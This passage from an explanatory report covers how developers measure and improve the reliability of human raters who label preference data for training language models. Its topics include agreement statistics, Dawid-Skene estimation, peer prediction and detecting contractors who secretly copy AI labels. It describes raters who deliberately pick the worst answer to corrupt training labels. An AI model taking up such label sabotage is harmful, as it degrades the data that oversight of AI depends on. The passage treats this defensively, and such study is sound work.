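$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = -0.11.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these two raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance. If each had used both labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. For InstructGPT's comparisons, chance agreement would be about 50 per cent if ties are ignored and the better answer is equally likely to be in either position. Under those assumptions, kappa is about 0.45 for the selected raters and about 0.55 for the held-out raters.

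Kappa is lower when one label dominates, even if raters agree just as often. If two raters agree on 90 per cent of answers and each calls 90 per cent of them acceptable, kappa is 0.44, compared with 0.8 if each calls half of them acceptable. A developer therefore shouldn't compare kappas from datasets with very different mixes of labels. Kappa is also no better than percentage agreement at detecting shared mistakes.

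### Selecting for agreement

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to recruit reliable raters on Mechanical Turk. They accepted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. After reading definitions and worked examples, 200 of these workers judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original. The researchers then compared the workers' answers with their own.

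The test also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Despite their records, 62 of the 200 workers failed it. Of the rest, eight answered everything correctly and 18 came close enough to continue. These 26 could then do ten longer tasks, each with four summaries to score, and the 12 who finished them all joined the final list. The process cost $514, or about $43 per selected worker.

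The selected workers agreed with each other much more than other workers did. On a new task, eight of them reached 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection process, alpha was 0.08.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the selected workers' scores with experts' on a random sample of 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.61 to 0.65. The true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', so it was possible for a rater to match the experts' judgments closely. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their process needed a separate check for correctness.

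### Training raters to agree

Training can fix misunderstandings that screening can't catch. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters an induction, detailed instructions for each task and a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions. The researchers also changed the instructions as they learned what was confusing. At first they asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but raters had to guess too much about how someone would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

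Changing the instructions also changes which labels are correct. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both instructions could give the same pair opposite labels. A developer therefore has to update the answer key whenever the guidelines change, or raters who follow the new guidelines will be marked wrong. According to Tom's Hardware, one Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, which would make it hard to keep the key fair.

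Training can also teach a group to agree on an interpretation that nobody outside it shares. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Common Law Annotations*. Six pairs of researchers started with the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair then developed its own guidelines for scoring chatbot replies on these qualities.

Two of the pairs scored 50 replies independently, discussed their disagreements for up to half an hour and scored the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to new replies. Both pairs reached the target, although their agreement dropped when they first saw new replies. The other four pairs also discussed their disagreements but got new replies each time, and none reached 0.7. Some of the first two pairs' success may therefore have come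 from remembering particular replies.

Agreement between the first two pairs was lower than agreement within them because their guidelines interpreted the criteria differently. For information content, one pair scored how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was factually correct. For humanlikeness, one pair deliberately ignored whether the reply was appropriate, and the other took grammatical errors into account. Two of the remaining groups ignored the preceding conversation when rating humanlikeness, so a reply that merely repeated the user's words could score highly, while another two groups marked such a reply down.

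Lee and colleagues then gave each set of guidelines to Mechanical Turk workers, who scored 400 replies. With the first two pairs' guidelines, kappa for humanlikeness was 0.19 and 0.30 among workers using the same version and 0.09 between workers using different versions. For information content, kappa was 0.09 and 0.20 within versions and 0.13 between them, which shows no clear divergence. Agreement on appropriateness was higher, with a kappa of 0.37 even between versions. Groups seem to diverge less when people already share an idea of what the term they are rating means.

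These workers had also qualified by reaching an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a pilot task, but they agreed with one another far less on the main task. Some drop is natural, because two people who each match a third imperfectly usually match each other less well. But some workers probably also passed the pilot by luck, as the weaker applicants did in the 40-question test.

### Hidden questions, repeated items and audits

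A qualification test measures how people perform when they know they are taking a test. A developer can check how they work afterwards by mixing questions from the answer key into the ordinary work, but these need to look like the rest. An attention check of the kind Zhang and colleagues used can show that someone isn't reading, but not whether a careful reader judges well.

Hidden questions take time to produce useful results. If a rater judges 100 items a day and one in twenty is a hidden question, collecting 40 results takes eight working days and collecting 200 takes 40. A rater whose work deteriorates could produce hundreds of poor labels before their score clearly changes. The developer can use a larger share of hidden questions for new raters and reduce it once they have a good record.

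Repeating an item checks a rater's consistency without an answer key. If a rater is right with probability $a$ on each two-way choice and makes mistakes independently each time, the two labels will match with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. That is 82 per cent for a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time, 68 per cent for one who is right 80 per cent of the time and 50 per cent for one who guesses. Repetition can therefore expose carelessness, but not a consistent error such as always misreading "helpful" in the same way.

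In an audit, a second person reviews the rater's work, ideally including the reasons for each label. The way a rater works can also reveal problems. One worker who had passed Zhang and colleagues' qualification test agreed poorly with the others on the longer tasks. According to the team's logs, this worker often submitted scores in less time than it would take to read the article. Removing that person raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

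Auditors need checking too. Auditors who see the rater's label first may go along with it, so it is better to have them judge at least some items blind. When an auditor and a rater disagree, the developer needs a way to settle who was right, or the auditor's mistakes become part of the answer key.

### Raters who guess or sabotage

Some raters don't try to rate well. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) includes an interview with a contractor for various AI companies who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

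The contractor was probably right about small numbers of such raters. Suppose careful judges would choose answer A over answer B 90 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the labels come from people who always reverse the careful verdict, A's share falls to 86 per cent and the gap in reward between the two answers shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.8. If those labels come from people who guess instead, A's share falls only to 88 per cent.

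Hidden questions easily catch raters who guess all the time. Someone who guesses on every two-way choice has about a 1 in 900 chance of getting at least 30 out of 40 right. A rater who guesses only when tired is harder to catch. If they are normally right 90 per cent of the time but guess on a fifth of the items, they will be right 82 per cent of the time and look like an honest rater of moderate ability. Someone who set out to corrupt labels for a particular purpose could do more damage than a careless rater and be harder to notice.

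### Raters who use AI

Contractors also hand the work to AI models. In the same article, Cox reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for this. One contractor said it happened all the time and that, in a group of thousands, many had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These few accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

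The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers use AI comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, for which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT, then applied it to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled 21 of them (46 per cent) as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) at a threshold of 98 per cent.

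The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 per cent therefore comes from using two different thresholds. With so few summaries, the statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20 to 61 per cent across the two estimates. The classifier seems to have worked well. It was right on 99 per cent of its own test examples, and it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

A month later, a larger study gave a similar result on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI for the same kind of summary. More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had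 collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. This figure counts researchers rather than workers, and other researchers may have received AI-written answers without noticing. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

These figures all concern writing, so they can't be used to infer how many raters ask a model which of two answers is better. A preference label alone contains no prose to examine for signs of model use, but statistical patterns across many raters' labels may reveal some cases.

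Using AI does not necessarily make an individual label worse. In the Prolific study, the summaries classified as AI-written kept 40 per cent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 per cent for those classified as human, but they were also much more alike. Such similarity would also matter for preference labels. If eleven raters work independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. If all eleven copy a model that is right 85 per cent of the time, each label is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 85 per cent of the time, and ten of the eleven labels the developer paid for add no information.

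### Prevention and the ban on AI detectors

Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to discourage another 720 Prolific workers from using AI. Some saw a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other models, some got the text as an image that they couldn't copy, and some couldn't copy or paste at all. The estimated rate of AI use was 28 per cent with no restrictions, 24 per cent with the request alone and 16 per cent with the request and the image together. A vaguer request to write "in your own words" had little effect.

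The direct request also led workers to keep fewer essential keywords in their summaries, even in those the classifier judged to be human. Blocking copy and paste removes useful evidence, because pasting is one of the clearest signs that a worker has used a model. Workers could also get around the block, since tools that could read text in images or answer a question without copying already existed by the time of the study.

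Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI doesn't solve the problem. The team found strong evidence that 31 workers had used it, such as impossibly fast completion or text pasted along with parts of the ChatGPT page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

According to Cox, some OpenAI contractors review others' work for signs of AI use, but their written instructions forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI-text detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. The reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

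Some evidence supports the ban. In a 2023 test by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. The test was tiny, but Velutharambath and colleagues reviewed later research and concluded that reliable detection in this kind of work is still not feasible, especially when a person and a model write together. The successful classifier in the 2023 study had the advantage of being trained on one known task and one known model.

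False accusations can be common even with a fairly good detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and a detector catches 60 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. It flags 60 people who used AI and 45 who didn't, so 43 per cent of the people it flags are innocent.

The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, and it isn't clear that they do better. According to Cox, OpenAI's reviewers watch for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. One contractor said that when people post examples in a chat channel and ask whether they are AI-generated, the answer is usually yes, but that doesn't show whether the answer was correct. Reviewers are also told not to explain their suspicions, because doing so would help people hide AI use, but this makes it harder for someone who is wrongly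 accused to respond.

Mercor forbids contractors to use language models for projects and told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to Mint, it also requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI. Such monitoring carries risks. In April 2026, workers sued Mercor after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, Bianet reported.

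### Pay and time limits

Pay and deadlines can both give raters a reason to rush. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid $1 per summary and estimated that each would take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the task into ChatGPT and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour. Hourly pay removes that incentive, although a developer may then start setting time limits.

Pay rates vary widely. The general research job at Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour, and Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50. Mint reports rates of up to $150 for poets and $250 for dermatologists. Many other data workers earn far less. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

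Two-thirds of them also spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 per cent were paid for that time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week would reduce real pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight to less than $12. Screening can be poorly paid too. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their qualification test, which they calculated came to $2 an hour.

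In a union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey may have attracted people with complaints, and it measured opinions rather than the accuracy of labels. Still, a rater who can't finish reading two long answers in time might choose the one that looks better.

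Highly qualified raters can face similar pressure. A communications specialist told Bianet that a leading AI lab had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that contractors were not paid for tasks that took longer. The project's workforce then tripled, and the specialist's paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over the last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines.

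Tight time limits also make monitoring harder. Very fast work is one of the main signs reviewers use to spot guessing or AI use, but a short deadline makes honest raters work fast too. A developer could set a more sensible limit by timing careful people on a sample of the work, and could pay raters for their reading time even when an item is unusually long.

### Removing raters

The cutoff for removing raters needs more care than the cutoff for hiring them, because the developer applies it repeatedly. Suppose a developer tests each rater on 40 hidden questions every fortnight and dismisses anyone who scores below 75 per cent. A rater who agrees with the answer key 80 per cent of the time in the long run has a 16 per cent chance of failing each check, and an 83 per cent chance of failing at least one of the first ten. Combining results from several checks avoids most of these mistaken dismissals,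 although recent scores should count for more if the developer is worried that someone's work has changed.

A low score can also mean that the answer key is wrong or that the rater is following old instructions. Checking the missed questions before dismissing a rater may reveal this. If a developer routinely removes people for disagreeing with a faulty key, the remaining raters will be those who share its errors, and their agreement will rise as the labels get worse.

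The developer must also decide what to do with the labels a dismissed rater has produced. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written responses, 57 per cent excluded them, 27 per cent kept them with a warning label and 14 per cent kept them and treated them like any others. Some gave more than one answer. If the developer has recorded who produced each label, it can have someone else redo a sample of the dismissed rater's work and discard only the part that seems unreliable.

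## Estimating reliability without an answer key

A developer who knows none of the correct labels can still estimate how accurate raters are by comparing their answers. Accurate raters often agree because they arrive at the same right answers, while someone who guesses agrees with others about as often as chance would predict. If raters make their mistakes independently, three raters are enough to calculate each one's accuracy from how often they agree.

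### Three raters and no key

Suppose raters choose between two equally common labels, and each is as accurate on one label as on the other. Raters 1 and 2, who are right with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Let $b = 2a - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one who guesses and negative for one who is usually wrong. Let $c_{12}$ be twice the agreement rate, minus 1. Then the formula reduces to $c_{12} = b_1 b_2$. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) gives a more general version for any number of labels.

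The developer can observe $c_{12}$ but not $b_1$ or $b_2$, and a single pair doesn't reveal them. Agreement of 74 per cent could come from raters who are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or from two who are each right about 85 per cent of the time. A third rater adds two more agreement rates. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ gives $b_1^2 b_2 b_3$, and dividing by $c_{23}$, which equals $b_2 b_3$, leaves

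$$b_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Take three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The developer sees only these agreement rates.

| Pair | Agreement | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The last column gives $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $b_1 = 0.8$ and rater 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. Dividing $c_{12}$ and $c_{13}$ by 0.8 gives $b_2 = 0.6$ and $b_3 = 0.4$, so raters 2 and 3 are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time.

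The calculation needs many shared items. If the three raters have judged only 100 items together, the agreement rate for raters 2 and 3 has a standard error of about five percentage points. If those two agree on 58 items instead of 62, the estimate for rater 1 rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and at 56 items it reaches an impossible 107 per cent. With 10,000 shared items, the typical error in the estimate is about one point.

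### Raters who are mostly wrong

Raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same table, because their values of $b$ are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and multiplying any two cancels the minus signs. When there are only two labels, two raters who are both wrong pick the same label, so raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as raters who are usually right.

The developer therefore has to assume that raters mostly beat chance. Knowing that one particular rater does is enough, because the signs of the $c$ values then determine whether each of the others does. A very small answer key can establish this for one rater. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time would get most of eleven test questions wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, so eleven questions are easily enough to tell that rater from one who is right 10 per cent of the time.

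The questions used to settle the sign have to resemble the real work, though. On a batch of items that express a popular misconception, raters might each be right only 30 per cent of the time, and a developer who had settled the sign with easier questions would calculate 70 per cent, with no warning of the error.

### Raters who copy

Now suppose raters 1 and 2 both copy a source that is right 70 per cent of the time, while rater 3 works alone and is right 90 per cent of the time. The copiers always agree, so $c_{12} = 1$. Each has $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ with rater 3. The formula then gives

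$$b_1^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.32}{0.32} = 1, \qquad b_3^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{1} = 0.1024.$$

It scores both copiers as perfect and the best rater as 66 per cent accurate, so a developer who acted on these scores would dismiss the only person doing the job properly.

A fourth rater makes this kind of copying detectable. If all four raters make independent errors, $c_{12}c_{34}$, $c_{13}c_{24}$ and $c_{14}c_{23}$ should be equal. If the fourth rater is independent and right 80 per cent of the time, $c_{12}c_{34}$ is 0.48 here, while the other two products are about 0.08. This mismatch points to copying between either raters 1 and 2 or raters 3 and 4, but the products alone don't show which.

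None of these checks helps if all the raters rely on the same source. Suppose a popular belief is right on 75 per cent of items, and each rater independently follows it 95 per cent of the time. Their agreement rates fit the model perfectly and imply 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure is how often they follow the belief, and each rater is right on only 72.5 per cent of items.

Traganitis and Giannakis address coordinated groups of saboteurs. They put all the raters' agreement rates in one large table. Honest raters' columns follow a simple pattern, because a few numbers per rater determine all of them, and an algorithm splits the raters by whether they fit it. Traganitis and Giannakis then identify the honest group by assuming either that one particular rater is trustworthy or that more than half of all the raters are.

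### The Dawid-Skene model

The three-rater formula gives each rater a single accuracy, but many raters make one kind of mistake more than another. For example, a rater who tends to favour whichever answer comes first might wrongly choose the first answer more often than the second.

| | Chooses first answer | Chooses second answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second answer is better | 0.35 | 0.65 |

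This rater is right 80 per cent of the time overall. But if three raters all behave this way, the formula estimates each one's accuracy at about 84 per cent, because their shared habit makes them agree more often.

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model based on such matrices for working out patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the model gives each rater a confusion matrix and assumes that raters' responses are independent once the true label is fixed. The paper calls this assumption debatable but the model very useful in practice.

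The matrices and the true labels each have to be estimated from the other. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation, which starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority verdicts, and then alternates between estimating the matrices and re-estimating the labels.

In the expectation step, the procedure takes the current matrices as correct and computes the probability of each possible true label for each item. If $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$, then the probability that item $i$ has true label $t$ is

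$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,y_{ij}}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer and the products run over everyone who labelled the item.

Suppose the current accuracy estimates for three raters are 90, 80 and 70 per cent on both labels. The best rater chooses A and the other two choose B. The evidence for A is $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.054$ and for B it is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.056$, so B has a probability of only 51 per cent, whereas a majority vote would simply record B.

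In the maximisation step, the procedure takes those probabilities as correct and recounts each rater's successes and mistakes:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]$ is 1 if the rater answered $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover the items that rater labelled. The disputed item counts as 0.49 of a success for the best rater and 0.51 for each of the others. The procedure also updates how common each label is, then repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

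Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution. Starting from majority votes usually steers it towards a solution in which raters do better than chance. If the majority is wrong on most items, the procedure will start with mostly wrong answers and probably end with them.

For decades, nobody had a good account of when the data determine the answer. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) reports that researchers first settled special cases with two labels, including one in which each rater has a single accuracy. With more than two labels, the sign ambiguity becomes an ambiguity about which label is which, so the data may show that raters reliably sort items into three groups without showing which label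 belongs to each group.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that agreement between pairs of raters can be enough to recover each rater's confusion matrix, except for which label is which. Their main method requires two separate groups of raters. For every label, each group must include a specialist who rarely gives that label to items that belong under another. Ibrahim and Fu's method requires only one such group.

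Both results matter for assigning work, because agreement between raters can't be measured if they never judge the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having every pair of raters label some items in common. Ibrahim and Fu show that where this is too expensive, a developer can choose two raters to share items with the others and use their labels to fill in the missing agreement rates.

### Using reliability to train a model

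Developers can apply the same procedure to preference labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses confusion matrices with three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A rater's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of being right for each of the three true labels. The method picks the most probable true label for each comparison and discards those where that label is a tie.

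It then weights each remaining comparison during training by how strongly reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters are unanimous, the weight is 0.88. If they split three to two, the weight is 0.51, which is still more than half that of a unanimous comparison.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, and on part of HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons. They trained two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with DPO and two related methods, using either simple aggregation of the labels or their own procedure. They then evaluated the results on two benchmarks that use an AI judge to compare answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

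The reliability procedure did better in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. With DPO on MultiPref, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the harder benchmark from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 6.1 to 26.1 per cent, came where ordinary training had badly damaged the model, and it still left the model below the 36.9 per cent it scored before any of this training.

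Better knowledge of the raters may explain only part of these gains. The procedure also discarded many more doubtful items, because it classified 29 per cent of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12 per cent under simple aggregation. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped the comparisons in which raters reported the least confidence, the win rate rose to 45.2 per cent, about half of the full gain. This simpler filter helped much less on the other benchmark.

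HelpSteer2 also does not record who made each label. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as a rater, which gave six artificial raters who may each combine many people's work. The six scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Training still improved, but a developer couldn't use these scores to decide whom to keep. On MultiPref, where identities were available, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very little.

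The method also assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device and do not claim that one answer is objectively correct. Still, like filtering for consistency, the method can reduce the influence of people with minority tastes or values.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an expert

A rater who is always wrong about a two-way choice is as informative as one who is always right, provided the developer knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build this into the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each expert $k$ a trust weight $\alpha_k$:

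$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_k(r_A - r_B))}.$$

A positive weight means the expert tends to prefer what the reward model scores highly. A weight near zero gives the expert's labels almost no influence, and a negative weight reverses them. The method learns the weights and the reward model together. Every expert's labels train the same reward model, so the method can compare experts who never judged the same items. The quality of that comparison depends on how well the reward model generalises from one expert's items to another's.

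The sign ambiguity recurs here and is more dangerous. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a system trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite of what people wanted. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting the reward model at zero and giving all the experts equal initial trust. The first update is then roughly a majority vote, and later updates reinforce its result.

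In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who tended to give the opposite verdict, this method found the right direction every time. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it never did. Starting the reward model from large random values cut the success rate with a reliable majority to 36 per cent.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots. In a task where a robot arm had to sweep an object into place, and one of the four experts was an adversary, their method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. The best competing method had roughly half that success rate, and one that treated all experts as equally reliable stayed near zero. The competing methods were designed to find individual bad labels, so a consistently bad expert was a hard test for them. The gap was much smaller when the fourth expert guessed instead of opposing the others.

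All of these experts were computer programs with fixed habits, and people are seldom so consistently wrong. A rater might be consistently wrong after misreading a scale and thinking 1 is the top score. The method would have more trouble learning from the contractor who told Cox about sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer. In the simulations, experts who reversed their verdicts only some of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so the method ignored them more than it corrected them.

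### Users as raters

Chatbot companies can also collect preference labels by occasionally showing users two answers and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted, but many click carelessly, and the company can't give them a qualifying test or easily ask them to judge the same item twice. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two answers with different models, one better than the other. A careful user should prefer the better model's answers more often, while a careless one will choose each model's answers about equally often.

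If careful people would choose the better model's answer with average probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user would pick the better model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would do so in about 27. Expectation-maximisation estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, and then how attentive each user is likely to be.

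The developer needs a separate estimate of $\mu$, because a user who picks the better model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$ or barely attentive with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons, so the method still needs a small amount of trusted judgment.

The test used 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. Their choices came from a reward model when they were paying attention and from a coin toss when they weren't. Removing the least attentive fifth before DPO raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 63 to 67 per cent on one set of prompts and from 67 to 73 per cent on another. With a different mix of users, the gains were six points and one point. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59 per cent. Perfect knowledge of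 who was attentive would have raised it to 67 per cent.

Real users will be harder to sort by reliability. Someone who wants short answers may carefully and consistently prefer the weaker model, and the method would treat that person as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts to reduce this problem, but two people can ask the same question and want different kinds of answers.

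### Peer prediction

The methods so far take the labels as given and estimate how good they are. Peer prediction uses the same information to pay or score raters so that careful work earns more. It assumes that an informed answer helps predict other informed people's answers.

Paying raters simply for agreeing could let them earn well by always choosing the more common label. A method called correlated agreement removes this incentive. It takes how often two raters' labels match on the same item and subtracts how often their labels match on different items. Raters who always give the same label match every time in both cases, so they score zero.

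If the two labels are equally common, two careful raters who are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of shared items and 50 per cent of mismatched ones. Their score is the difference, 0.32, which is half of $c_{12}$ from the three-rater calculation. The scheme therefore shares that calculation's two weaknesses. If everybody swapped the labels, all the scores would stay the same, and two raters who copied one source would score $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, more than the careful pair.

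### Answers that are more common than people expect

In the Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. This method can work on a single question, whereas correlated agreement needs many questions.

Suppose raters judge plausible medical claims and know that half are true, that 90 per cent of raters believe a true claim, and that 60 per cent believe a false one. A majority vote will accept every claim, true or false.

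A rater who believes the claim should think it 60 per cent likely to be true, since $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$, and so should expect 78 per cent of raters to believe it. A rater who doubts it should think it 20 per cent likely to be true and expect 66 per cent to believe it. If the claim is false, raters predict on average that about 73 per cent will believe it, but only 60 per cent do. "False" therefore gets 40 per cent of the votes, more than the roughly 27 per cent that raters predicted.

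The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues developed later, chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Here it correctly chooses "false". For a true claim, 90 per cent would believe it and the average prediction would be 77 per cent, so the rule would correctly choose "true". The rule does better than a majority vote because the doubters know their view is unusual, while many believers don't realise how many people doubt the claim.

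The truth serum turns this into a payment. The main part of a person's score is

$$\log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}},$$

and a second part rewards accurate predictions. On the false claim, doubters earn 0.42 from the main part and believers lose 0.20. But a believer doesn't know which kind of claim this is. Averaging over both possibilities, a believer expects 0.02 from answering honestly and −0.33 from switching to "false", so honesty pays even for someone who turns out to be wrong.

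All of this depends on raters knowing roughly how common each opinion is in each situation. A fringe belief can be surprisingly popular just because most people underestimate how many others hold it. And if nobody in the group knows the truth, there is no informed minority for the rule to find.

### Detecting raters who copy an AI

Handing work to an AI model is a practical example of how raters can copy one source. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to find raters who do this. The developer has an AI model label the items, then compares raters only across items that received the same AI label.

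On items the AI labelled A, raters who copied it always answered A, so they agree as often on different items as on the same one and score zero. Careful raters will have answered B where the AI was wrong, often on the same items as each other. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and two raters are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, the raters' score falls from 0.32 to about 0.16, still above the copiers' zero.

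A model may give different labels when asked twice, so two raters who both use it can share information that is missing from the developer's own copy of its labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five language models. Accounting for the AI labels reduced the information shared by raters who copied from a model, but didn't eliminate it. People's labels still had more in common with each other than with the copied labels when the developer used the same model as the cheaters, but this was less dependable when the models differed. A developer who doesn't know which model raters use can try several and keep each rater's lowest score.

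For the main test, the researchers replaced some of the raters in real datasets with artificial cheaters. Some cheaters reported GPT-4's labels, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers then measured how often a method would rank a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is chance. On preference labels, their own method scored 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement, 0.68 for Dawid-Skene and 0.65 for plain agreement. The difference was especially clear with unfavourable mixes of cheaters, where the other methods could fall below chance, ranking cheaters above honest raters more often than not.

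On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the advantage over ordinary correlated agreement was only 0.01 or 0.02. Dawid-Skene can also do better when AI users are rare or all use different models, because their labels then differ from those of most other raters.

A developer can use a score of 0.85 to decide whose work to examine, but it is too weak to justify dismissing anyone. Some original raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or were also cheating. The method is designed to catch people who skip the work on some or all items, so it may miss someone who forms a judgment and then blends it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues add that if AI models become much better than people at a task, what people still have in common could be their mistakes, which the method would then reward.

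### Scoring a strong model with a weak one

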